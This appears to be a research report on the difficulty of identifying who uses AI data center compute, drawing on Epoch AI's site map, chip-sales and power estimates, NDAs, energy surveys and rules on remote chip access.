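Epoch AI's documentation lists the labels confident, likely and speculative but doesn't define them or give probabilities. The wording on the site pages hints at what they mean. Microsoft is "likely" the user at Vineland, while Google DeepMind, labeled speculative at Google's Omaha campus, "possibly" uses it.

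The table shows how many of the 37 sites with the least compute at their full planned size have each label in the September data. Where a site has more than one user, the table uses the strongest label.

| User label | Sites | Companies named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 11 | Meta (9), SpaceXAI (1), Microsoft (1) |
| Likely | 4 | Alibaba, Microsoft, G42, Meta |
| Speculative | 9 | OpenAI (6), Google DeepMind (2), Anthropic (1) |
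| None | 13 | |

Of the 37 sites, 24 have a named user, but nine of those names are speculative. Eight of those nine sites were running in early September, with about 710,000 H100e in total. The 13 sites with no named user had about 1.4 million H100e.

In all 11 cases labeled "confident," the user is the company that owns the chips, and in most of them that company is Meta. Whenever Epoch AI names an outside company as the user of one of these sites, it labels the identification "likely" or "speculative." It is confident about outside users at some larger sites, such as OpenAI at Abilene.

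A confident label for Meta doesn't mean that its AI lab uses the site, because Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and ads. For Google, Epoch AI tries to name the lab, Google DeepMind, and marks the label speculative. It could probably have been more confident if it had just written "Google", so the labels for the two companies aren't comparable.

Five of the six speculative OpenAI labels are at sites where CoreWeave owns the chips. OpenAI is a reasonable guess for the user of these sites, but not the only one. Meta began signing large cloud deals in late 2025, including one with CoreWeave, and Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier in April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

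It's also unclear when analysts enter a speculative name and when they leave the user field empty. Google's sites in Papillion, Nebraska, and Waltham Cross, near London, list DeepMind as a speculative user. Five other Google sites among the 37 list no user, although Google owns the chips there too. Analysts could raise the share of sites with a named user just by adding more such guesses.

The 74% in the November data is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of sites whose users Epoch AI has really identified. Google's Omaha campus and QTS Eagle Mountain, which are outside this group of 37, also have user labels marked speculative. If those 11 speculative labels hadn't changed by November, at most 60 of the 96 sites had a user label rated likely or better.

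### Vineland and the reseller problem

The evidence that Microsoft is the user at Vineland is stronger than the "likely" label suggests. Baxtel reports that Nebius said in September 2025 that it would deliver dedicated capacity to Microsoft from the new data center. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, lists Microsoft as the end customer. Nebius doesn't name Microsoft on its website for residents, referring only to "leading U.S. companies and research institutions".

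Microsoft may not be the only customer, though. Tom's Hardware, which Epoch AI cites, reported that Microsoft secured 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips through Nebius. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase has 22,500 chips on 50 MW, so 100,000 chips would need about 220 MW. DataOne plans up to 300 MW at the Vineland site, which would leave about 80 MW for other customers even if Microsoft's whole order went there.

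Knowing the customer doesn't settle who uses the chips either. Microsoft also sells cloud computing, and it could use the Vineland chips to train its own models, to run OpenAI's models for its cloud customers, or to serve businesses that have nothing to do with either. Epoch AI's user field is meant for the AI lab, but at Vineland it may hold the name of a second cloud company.

Cleanview's entry describes the on-site power plant as not yet running, with only about 5 MW available from the local utility, while Epoch AI counts 50 MW as running since early 2026. Cleanview's entry may be out of date. If it isn't, most of the chips had no power, so nobody could have been using them.

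A confidence label can also get lost when people copy the data. The satellite-image view of Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* lists the user as "Microsoft", without the word "likely", and the site's name puts Microsoft first with no label. Site names are inconsistent too. Abilene's begins with its user, Dalton's with its chip owner and Richmond's with its landlord, so anyone who sorts the map by name will mix up users, chip owners and landlords.

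### Google Omaha

Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, has no outside landlord or cloud company to hide the user, but analysts still can't tell which part of Google uses the chips. Epoch AI's only listed source for the site is a draft air permit that describes the cooling towers. Such permits are very useful for estimating power. For one Omaha building, analysts' estimate of cooling capacity from an image was within 1% of the figure in a permit. But a cooling-tower permit wouldn't normally identify which part of Google, such as DeepMind, uses the chips.

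DeepMind is a plausible user of a Google site because it needs a lot of compute and Google owns the chips, but it is only one of several large users within Google. About half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, and DeepMind shares the other half with work such as recommendation systems. Google also rents its TPUs to Anthropic, so some chips at a Google site could be training models that compete with DeepMind's.

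The company-wide split doesn't help much in working out who uses a single campus. Google could give DeepMind almost all of Omaha or almost none of it, and either would fit the same average.

Google Cloud's half includes businesses that pay to use Gemini, DeepMind's own model. An analyst estimating how much compute DeepMind has for training would leave out the chips serving those businesses. The same chips would count in an estimate of how much compute runs DeepMind's models, so a single user field can't support both estimates.

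This guess will matter more as the campus grows. Epoch AI projects that Omaha's computing capacity will rise from 199,000 H100e to 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028.

### How Colossus 1 changed users

A correct label can also become wrong without any visible change at the site. xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis for its own models, so until spring 2026 an analyst could confidently have named xAI as both the owner and the user of the chips.

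SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity at Colossus 1. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that this capacity is over 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 MW, and that it would be available within the month. Epoch AI puts it at about 300,000 H100e. SpaceX still owned the chips, but Anthropic, a competing AI developer, could now use them.

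Anthropic didn't need new chips, chillers or substations for this. Satellite images and permits from April and June could look identical. Electricity records might show a change in how busy the chips were, but not who was using them.

Analysts learned of Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX because the companies announced it, and both had reasons to do so. The extra compute let Anthropic raise its customers' usage limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public. Two companies with less to gain from publicity could have made the same deal without disclosing it.

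A map that still named xAI as the user would overstate xAI's compute by 300,000 H100e and understate Anthropic's by the same amount. The map's total would be right, but the difference between the two developers' compute would be off by 600,000 H100e.

Colossus 2 soon became harder to label as well. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) first wrote on his blog that xAI was keeping Colossus 2, the larger site, for its own work. On June 11 he added that Anthropic had booked capacity there too and that Google had also bought capacity from xAI, though he didn't specify at which site. For a site like this, analysts need to know how much capacity each company uses and from what date, as well as the companies' names.

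Each of Epoch AI's chip records gives a date and the chips' user on that date, so the database can show a change like the one at Colossus 1, but only if somebody learns of the change and adds a new record. An old record's "confident" label reflects how sure the analysts were when they added the record, and the chip owner may have found another customer since then.

### Project names and single-purpose companies

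Developers and officials often use a code name for a project they aren't ready to announce, and some of these names stay in use. Epoch AI's map still lists a Microsoft campus in Cumming, Iowa, as Project Osmium. An analyst who finds a code name in council minutes has to identify the company from other evidence, such as the address or the design of the buildings.

Other project names, such as OpenAI's Stargate, are public and cover several sites. Epoch AI records a project for 17 of its 96 sites, using the same three confidence labels. These names can help identify a user, but they can also make weak evidence look stronger. For an Amazon campus in Berwick, Pennsylvania, Epoch AI lists Project Rainier as the project and Anthropic as the user, and labels both speculative. Project Rainier is the name of the Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses, so the guess about the user may follow from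 the guess about the project and not be separate evidence.

A developer can set up a single-purpose company to buy the land, apply for the permits and borrow the money for one project. The ordinary reason for doing this is to keep the project's debts and legal risks separate from the rest of the developer's business, but it also means that the name on a deed or permit may be unfamiliar. Analysts can sometimes connect the company to its parent through a shared address, a signature or a later financial filing, but this usually identifies only the developer or landlord, not the tenant.

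Sales can also make old paperwork misleading. In 2021, the energy company Talen announced that site work had begun at Berwick for a data center and a cryptocurrency mine. Its data center business, Cumulus, finished the first building's shell in January 2023 and was still looking for a tenant. Amazon bought the campus for $650 million in March 2024. An analyst who relied on the early permits would identify the wrong owner and possibly the wrong kind of computing.

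### Nondisclosure agreements

Before discussing a project, data center developers often ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep certain information secret.

Developers want nondisclosure agreements mainly because of competition. *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) cites Stacie McDonald, whose marketing firm helps developers communicate with residents. She explains that a developer usually contacts a town while still comparing sites, and the agreement keeps other towns that want the project from learning which properties it is considering. Developers also want to protect their financing plans then, along with engineering designs that may contain trade secrets and the names of companies that might lease space. A large lease could move the share price of a publicly traded tenant, which gives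 that company another reason to control when the news comes out.

Residents object that they may hear about a data center only after officials have agreed to it and perhaps negotiated tax breaks. Saxena cites a Gulf States Newsroom investigation that found dozens of elected officials in Louisiana had signed NDAs for large projects, including data centers for Amazon and Meta. *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Hawkins, 2026) describes residents' objections to one such project in Boyce, Louisiana. The advocacy group Public Citizen suspects a political motive for the secrecy, arguing in *The Secret Data Center Buildout* (2026) that most Americans oppose AI data centers in their communities and that the big technology companies know it.

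Both sides have a point, but their arguments are mostly about the planning stage. By the time a site is on Epoch AI's map, it is already visible in satellite images. McDonald herself called these projects the "worst kept secret ever", because the construction workers tell the whole town. Those workers know they are building a data center, but they are much less likely to know which AI developer will rent the chips.

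Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, after five Wisconsin communities had signed them. Amazon followed in October, days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the practice. OpenAI made a similar pledge in November but kept narrow protections for confidential business information.

These pledges don't necessarily cover a company's partners or contractors. One OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. This gap is a serious obstacle to identifying users, because an AI developer that rents its compute often leaves dealings with officials to its partners.

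Public Citizen wants states to intervene. A state ban on NDAs with officials would probably reveal developers more often than users, since officials can release only what they know. An application may not name the tenant, as in the early papers for Edged's project in Atlanta. Sometimes even the developer doesn't know who the tenant will be, as when Cumulus finished its building at Berwick without one.

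Banning NDAs for local officials wouldn't make public the contract between a cloud company and its customer, because those officials usually aren't a party to it. A state that wanted to know the user would have to ask the chip owner, and ask again whenever the customer changed. If Tennessee had required disclosure only when xAI opened Colossus 1 in 2024, the public record would still list xAI as the user.

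## Tracing compute through chip sales, spending and disclosures

Chip companies report their sales, and AI developers sometimes tell investors how much power their data centers have. An analyst can use figures like these to estimate how much AI compute a company owns or uses without knowing where any of it is.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPUs.

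Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign, because Nvidia mostly reports its largest cloud customers' combined share of its data center revenue, which is about half. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's part of Meta's spending would have fallen while Meta was investing heavily in AI. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

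Hyperscalers also pay less per chip, so their share of revenue slightly understates their share of chips. The correction is:

Chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − hyperscalers' market share × discount) / (1 − discount)

With half the market and a discount of 5% to 10%, hyperscalers get about 3% to 6% more chips for their money.

### How much compute has a named owner

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to work out how many chips have a known owner. Of 20.2 million chips, they attribute 15.7 million (about 78%) to named companies, 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners.

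They call these figures chips, but Epoch AI's data are in H100e. Adding up the named owners confirms it:

- Five hyperscalers: 71% of 20.2 million = 14.3 million H100e
- CoreWeave: 0.85 million H100e
- xAI: 0.55 million H100e
- Total: 15.7 million H100e

A total in H100 equivalents (H100e) can differ from the number of physical chips. CoreWeave's 0.85 million H100e is about 520,000 chips, because many of them are newer than the H100 and count for more than one H100e each. At the same ratio, the 3.36 million H100e with "other" owners would be about 2 million chips. China probably has more chips than its H100e total, because an H20 counts for much less than one H100.

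Much of the "other" compute isn't secret, such as that held by dozens of neoclouds, projects backed by national governments, and Tesla, which disclosed 120,000 H100e in 2025. But Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. If the 3.36 million still includes those chips, they make up between 9% and 48% of it, and an analyst relying on the sales records would look for them in the wrong country.

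The "other" category is also what remains after Epoch AI subtracts everyone else's chips, so errors in those estimates affect it too. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that the analysts had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which inflated both "other" and the world total by about 1 million H100e. The April correction cut "other" by nearly a quarter. The error would also explain why Epoch AI at first put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, since their 14.3 million H100e is 67% of the old total and 71% of the new one.

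Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* can't fill in a map directly, because it doesn't track where chips are and it credits rented compute to the cloud company rather than the AI developer using it. But an analyst can compare what a company bought with what is installed at its known sites. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025, and that about half were at Abilene by September. The map's current timeline counts only one Abilene building by then, which puts the share closer to a quarter. The rest were at other Oracle sites or still on their way to a data center.

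### From OpenAI's power to its compute

OpenAI owns very few of the chips it uses, so ownership data reveal almost nothing about its compute. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total power over several years. The company reported 0.2 GW for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025.

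Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 1.9 GW to H100e in four steps:

1. Adjust the power figure. OpenAI rounds to the nearest 0.1 GW, and its own total could be slightly off. The analysts also allow a 10% chance that it means total facility power, in which case they divide by 1.1 to 1.7 to get IT power. The median after these adjustments is 1,950 MW.
2. Divide the power among chip generations. The analysts assume that the chips OpenAI added each year match what Nvidia was selling outside China half a quarter to two quarters earlier. They weight the sales by power, so if Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, 60% of the added power goes to the first.
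3. Convert the power to chips, as in the Atlanta example, using each chip's share of its server's power (1,833 watts for a GB200) and the usual IT overhead.
4. Convert each type of chip to H100e and add them up.

The result is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The second step strongly affects this estimate. OpenAI would have about 1.3 million H100e if all 1,950 MW powered H100s, and about 2.4 million if it all powered GB200s.

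Epoch AI also made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because spending was growing quickly, the annual rate at the end of 2025 was higher than the total for the year. The analysts estimate that rate and then apply:

H100e = annual spending rate / (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

At $2 an hour per H100e, for example, $1 billion a year pays for about 57,000 H100e. This method gives an estimate of 1.64 million H100e for OpenAI, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

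CoreWeave's accounts suggest that converting between chips and money can work well. Epoch AI estimated the company's fleet from its disclosed chip counts and power. Assuming typical rental prices and 80% utilization, it calculated 2025 revenue of $4.93 billion, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

### What the agreement does and doesn't rule out

The two OpenAI estimates differ by only 6%, which is reassuring because some errors would affect one and not the other. A wrong rental price, for example, would change only the spending estimate. If the 1.9 GW were total facility power, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate, which is at or below the bottom of the range from spending. The spending figures therefore support reading the 1.9 GW as IT power.

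But both estimates may omit the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks that neither OpenAI's power figure nor its spending figure includes this compute, which could raise the total by up to about 25%. Both methods also assume that OpenAI mostly used Nvidia chips in 2025, and both depend on which generations it had, since newer chips provide more compute per megawatt and rent for more per hour. If both figures originally come from OpenAI's internal accounts, a mistake there could affect both estimates.

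The close match may also be partly luck. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the power method's 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its year-end power directly, while turning a year's spending into a year-end rate takes more assumptions.

Nvidia's annual report provides some weaker support. Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. OpenAI uses the same phrase to describe itself. Nvidia didn't give a percentage, though, so this doesn't help choose between 1.3 million and 2 million H100e.

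None of these figures shows where the chips are. The map listed two Abilene buildings, with about 254,000 H100e, as running by the end of 2025. That is about 15% of OpenAI's estimated total, and Abilene was its only operating Stargate campus. Most of the rest was in data centers belonging to Microsoft, CoreWeave and other cloud companies.

Epoch AI's estimates for the other leading developers rely on different kinds of evidence, and the width of the intervals reflects this.

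| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
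| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Two known campuses and company filings |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its compute was at Colossus 1 and 2, which are on the map. For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with Google's 5 million H100e and estimates that 69% of that compute was running. It then guesses that DeepMind used 35% of the half that serves Google Cloud and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Epoch AI says these shares involve a lot of guesswork.

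### Anthropic's unplaced compute

An estimate of a company's total compute can reveal capacity that nobody has matched to a site, and Anthropic is an example. Epoch AI starts with 1.4 GW of power for Anthropic at the end of 2025 and assumes that about 52% of it went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt. It uses 977 H100e per megawatt for Anthropic's Nvidia and Google chips. The blended figure is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives the 1.19 million H100e in the table.

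Analysts can place part of this at two Amazon campuses. The Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. A Mississippi campus had another 200,000 H100e or so, and Anthropic is probably its main user too, though the evidence is weaker. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at the two sites together. The remainder is:

Unplaced compute = 1.19 million − (0.5 to 0.7 million) = about 0.5 to 0.7 million H100e

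So roughly half of Anthropic's compute was somewhere else, though not necessarily at sites missing from the map. Some of it could be Google TPUs at a campus that the map attributes to DeepMind or to no one. The remainder is compute that analysts can't connect to Anthropic, because of hidden users as much as missing sites.

The size of the remainder is also very uncertain. It could be anywhere from 140,000 to 1.2 million H100e across the 90% interval for Anthropic's total.

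The weakest input is the 1.4 GW figure, which comes from a memo to OpenAI's investors and is OpenAI's estimate of a competitor. OpenAI had a reason to understate the figure, since that would make its own lead look larger, but it may also have guessed wrong. Epoch AI allows for a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

Spending data suggest a smaller total. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI, while the memo implies it had about 74% as much power. If Anthropic paid the same price for compute as OpenAI and grew at the same pace, its total would be 42% of OpenAI's spending-based estimate, or about 680,000 H100e. The two Amazon campuses could account for nearly all of that.

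There are good reasons to think Anthropic had more compute. Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic's spending may have risen mainly toward the end of the year. Anthropic also rented chips from Google, so it almost certainly had some compute outside the two Amazon campuses. But the claim that this remainder was as large as the two campuses combined depends heavily on the memo.

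The mix of chips matters much less. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers Epoch AI's estimate by only 15%. The analysts chose the share partly by looking at the Indiana campus, so the total isn't fully independent of the map, but the share's small effect limits that dependence.

### Official surveys of data centers

Governments could require the information that companies don't volunteer. So far, official reporting is mostly about energy, and participation has been low.

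The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began three voluntary pilot surveys of data centers in March 2026. It identified 196 companies operating data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each to report on at least one site (EIA, 2026). In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the agency listed survey topics including electricity use, floor area, cooling, the type of data center and "server metrics" (EIA, 2026). The list doesn't mention tenants or AI chips.

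Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published EIA figure for how many companies answered. Earlier voluntary surveys got few responses. An older EIA pilot approached 50 facilities and got nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. When a Texas state agency asked data center companies about their water use, fewer than a third replied, according to Martinez's *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (2026).

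On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed an annual national survey of every data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. It expects about 1,400 respondents and plans to start in 2027. EIA had told Warren that it intended to make a national survey mandatory, but the proposal doesn't specify whether this one would be, according to Voltgrid News. EIA would publish the results only in aggregate, so analysts couldn't use them to add a site to a map or identify its tenant.

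The aggregates could still be useful. If EIA published the total IT power of a state's data centers, analysts could convert it to H100e by assuming every server is an AI server. That would give an upper limit on the state's AI compute, and subtracting the compute at mapped sites would give an upper limit on what the map misses there.

The survey's definition of a data center also includes a marked-off part of a building, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A tenant's hall in a colocation building might so count separately, though it isn't clear whether the landlord or the tenant would report it. The article, from a Taiwanese news outlet, also describes a federally approved plan for utilities to register customers that use 50 MW or more. Such a register could include many sites too small for Epoch AI's US map, but the utility's customer in a leased building is often the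 landlord, not the tenant.

The Data Center Oversight Act, a bill in Congress, would require operators to disclose who owns a data center and would require EIA to publish information about the facility (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*). Companies that failed to report could face fines of up to $1 million a day. However, the disclosed owner might be only the landlord, in which case the tenant could remain unknown.

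The European Commission requires EU data centers with a power demand above 500 kilowatts to report, but the resulting list is far from complete. About 770 reported in the first round, roughly 36% of the more than 2,000 that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*.

Outside researchers can't easily use the individual reports either. After the Commission raised concerns about commercial confidentiality, Papaevangelou asked it for the data on each site with the names removed. The request covers energy use, water use, cooling efficiency and reuse of waste heat, none of which would identify a tenant or show whether a site has AI chips.

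### Comparing independent lists

With two separate lists of data centers, analysts can estimate how many sites are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations:

Estimated total = sites on list A × sites on list B / sites on both lists

Suppose list A has 100 sites, list B has 60, and 40 are on both. List A includes two-thirds of list B. If list B is a fair sample of all sites, list A should include about two-thirds of all sites, so the total is about 150. The two lists have 120 different sites, so about 30 are on neither list.

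This works only if being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. If the people who made list B took some of their leads from list A, or both teams read the same news stories, too many sites will match and the maps will look more complete than they are. With 50 matches instead of 40, for example, the estimated total falls to 120. The two lists together now have 110 different sites, so only 10 seem to be missing.

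Size causes a similar bias, because a gigawatt campus is likely to be on every list and a 20 MW building may be on none. Analysts can reduce this bias by comparing large and small sites separately. The opposite error occurs if one list is mostly American and the other mostly Chinese, because few sites will match and the estimated total will be too high. Comparing lists also cannot count the kinds of sites that neither team could have found.

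Public lists of AI data centers are probably too closely linked for a simple comparison, because Epoch AI takes leads from other databases and other researchers can read its map. The lists also count different things. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) from Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, counts Nvidia chips by owner or operator and includes chips that companies have only announced. Analysts would have to remove the announced chips before comparing the index with a map of running sites.

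Guidi and colleagues' list is a better candidate because it relies on commercial data and building footprints, though it doesn't identify which sites have AI chips. A government register would be even more independent, because owners have to report their sites even if no journalist has written about them. EIA couldn't publish its list, but it might be able to compare the list privately with a public map and release only the number of matches.

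These kinds of evidence are more useful together than alone because each helps answer different questions. In the table below, "owner" means the owner of the chips.

| Evidence | Total compute | Location | Owner | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip sales | Yes, worldwide | No | Large buyers only | No |
| A developer's power or cloud spending | Yes, for that developer | No | No | Yes |
| Satellite images and building permits | For one site, if it has one occupant | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
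| Tax-break papers and landlords' filings | Sometimes, for one tenant | Usually | Often | Sometimes |
| Official energy surveys | A ceiling at best | By region | No | No |
| Comparison of independent lists | Number of sites only | No | No | No |

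## What the gaps mean for compute estimates used in governance

Governments and researchers use compute estimates to compare countries, rank AI developers and decide which data centers a rule or treaty should cover. A gap that matters for one purpose may hardly matter for another. For example, naming the wrong user for a site doesn't affect estimates of how much compute is located in each country, but it can change how developers rank.

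### How uneven coverage distorts national shares

In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the performance recorded in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and China had about 15%. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI compute.

Low coverage alone wouldn't make these shares wrong. If the dataset had 15% of the compute in every country, the shares would be exactly right. The trouble starts when coverage differs between countries, because then:

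True share = (country's recorded compute / coverage there) / (sum of the same ratio for all countries)

The table applies this to the recorded shares, using only coverage rates from 10% to 20% and assuming 15% for the rest of the world.

| Coverage in the US | Coverage in China | True US share | True Chinese share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 15% | 75% | 15% |
| 20% | 10% | 63% | 25% |
| 10% | 20% | 84% | 8% |

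Every entry in the dataset could be correct in all three cases. The United States leads China in each, but by a factor that ranges from 2.5 to 10.

Coverage varied a lot between companies and chips. The dataset included about 43% of Meta's H100s, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. It included less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which probably made the US share too low. It also counted none of the roughly 1 million H20s that Nvidia had made for China. At the ratio Epoch AI uses for Zhangbei, those H20s would equal about 150,000 H100e, more than the 110,000 H100e the dataset recorded for all of China.

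The researchers acknowledge that adding one system can significantly change the distribution. They still call the country shares "likely robust" because they checked them against other data. But that check covers only China, where they compared their records with a market research firm's estimate of national computing performance. They found no reliable totals for other countries. By that comparison, their records covered 20% of China's computing performance at the end of 2024, the top of the range for global coverage. If that is right, China's true share was probably 15% or less, unless the market research firm also missed a lot.

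Trends over time are less reliable than the shares themselves. Between 2023 and 2024, Chinese performance in the dataset grew 3.5-fold, while the market research firm's total grew 1.7-fold. The dataset's coverage of China doubled from 10% to 20%, so about half of the apparent growth came from better records. Epoch AI's newer map has an extreme form of the same problem because it launched with only US sites. Any rise in the foreign share since then partly reflects where analysts have looked.

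The measured gap between the US and China also depends on the unit. The US total was about five times China's in 16-bit operations but nearly eight times in H100e (850,000 against 110,000), probably because more of the recorded Chinese systems used chips without fast 8-bit arithmetic.

### Location, ownership and use

A country's share of AI compute can be measured by the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own and could switch off, or the chips its companies can use to train or run models. Policymakers may need any of these measures, but maps mostly provide the first.

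*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2026) examines who operates data centers outside the United States. It covers 775 existing and planned projects worth $360 billion in 123 countries, and weights them by investment because few disclose their compute.

| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
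| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Unidentified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate projects that account for about half of the investment outside the United States. No operator could be identified for 36% of the investment, so the US share could be anywhere from 48%, if none of those projects has a US operator, to 84%, if all of them do. The true figure is probably toward the lower end, because large American cloud companies tend to announce their projects.

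The study's data end in the third quarter of 2024, and many of the projects aren't specifically for AI. The term "operator" covers both companies that run the buildings and companies that provide cloud services in them, so the category mixes landlords with chip owners. As the researchers point out, the Chinese figures are probably too low because public information on Chinese projects is scarce.

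Even so, the difference between location and control is large. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity, AI and otherwise, is in the United States. If US companies operate all of that and 48% of the rest, they operate about 76% of the total. Epoch AI's chip sales data give a similar figure for AI compute alone. US companies that Epoch can name owned about 78% at the end of 2025, while Chinese customers had about 6%, or up to 13% with the high estimate of smuggled chips.

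This matters for governments that build data centers at home to gain independence. The host country has legal authority over a building on its soil, but Washington may also claim authority over the American company that runs it. Richardson and colleagues stress that control depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation, not just on a legal claim. For the United States, operators abroad could record who uses the chips and enforce rules on compute that has already left the country.

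### When a company rents chips abroad

A data center's user can be based in a different country than its owner. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, describes a data center in Norway where the British cloud company Nscale served a Singapore company called Spring. Spring is a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for its US share sale didn't mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document listed Spring only as a significant customer.

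The chips equal about 4,500 H100e, or 0.4% of the compute Chinese customers owned at the end of 2025. One deal of this size hardly changes China's share, but a larger site can noticeably change two countries' shares at once, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose the world has 1 million H100e, with 600,000 in the United States, 100,000 in China and 50,000 in Malaysia. An American cloud company owns 30,000 of the H100e in Malaysia and rents them all to a Chinese developer. All other compute is owned and used by companies from the country where it is located.

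| Country | Share by location | Share by owner | Share by user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| China | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Malaysia | 5% | 2% | 2% |

A map could correctly list this site's location, chip count and owner and still understate the compute available to Chinese developers by almost a quarter. It would also show Malaysian companies as having two and a half times the compute they use.

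This is most likely to happen on a large scale in Southeast Asia. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are investing billions of dollars in new facilities there. American companies want space in the same markets and can end up in the same buildings as the Chinese companies. Shah and Feldman are mainly worried about spying, but they also observe that landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are, which is just as much a problem for anyone estimating national shares of compute. They put colocation at about a fifth of the world's computing capacity.

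### What this means for export controls

US export controls on AI chips originally focused on where the chips were shipped, but a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia or Norway without having them shipped to China. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making US cloud providers verify who used their servers to train AI models, but by September 2026 Shah and Feldman considered that effort effectively dead.

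Two months later, on November 19, 2026, an interim rule took effect that is meant to stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" to get around the limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data center that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

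Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. In H100e, the threshold is:

12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) = about 760 H100e

That is far less than anything on a public map. Ten cabinets of recent Nvidia chips in a colocation cage, drawing about 1 MW, would be more than twice the threshold, and ByteDance's chips in Norway would be about six times it. Satellite images can't help much with enforcing a rule like this, which depends on data centers and exporters checking their customers.

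The rule also covers changes after a chip has been exported. If a cloud company rents its chips to a European customer and later to a Chinese one, the second rental may need a license. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers already supplying significant compute to the listed companies have 90 days from November 19 to get a license.

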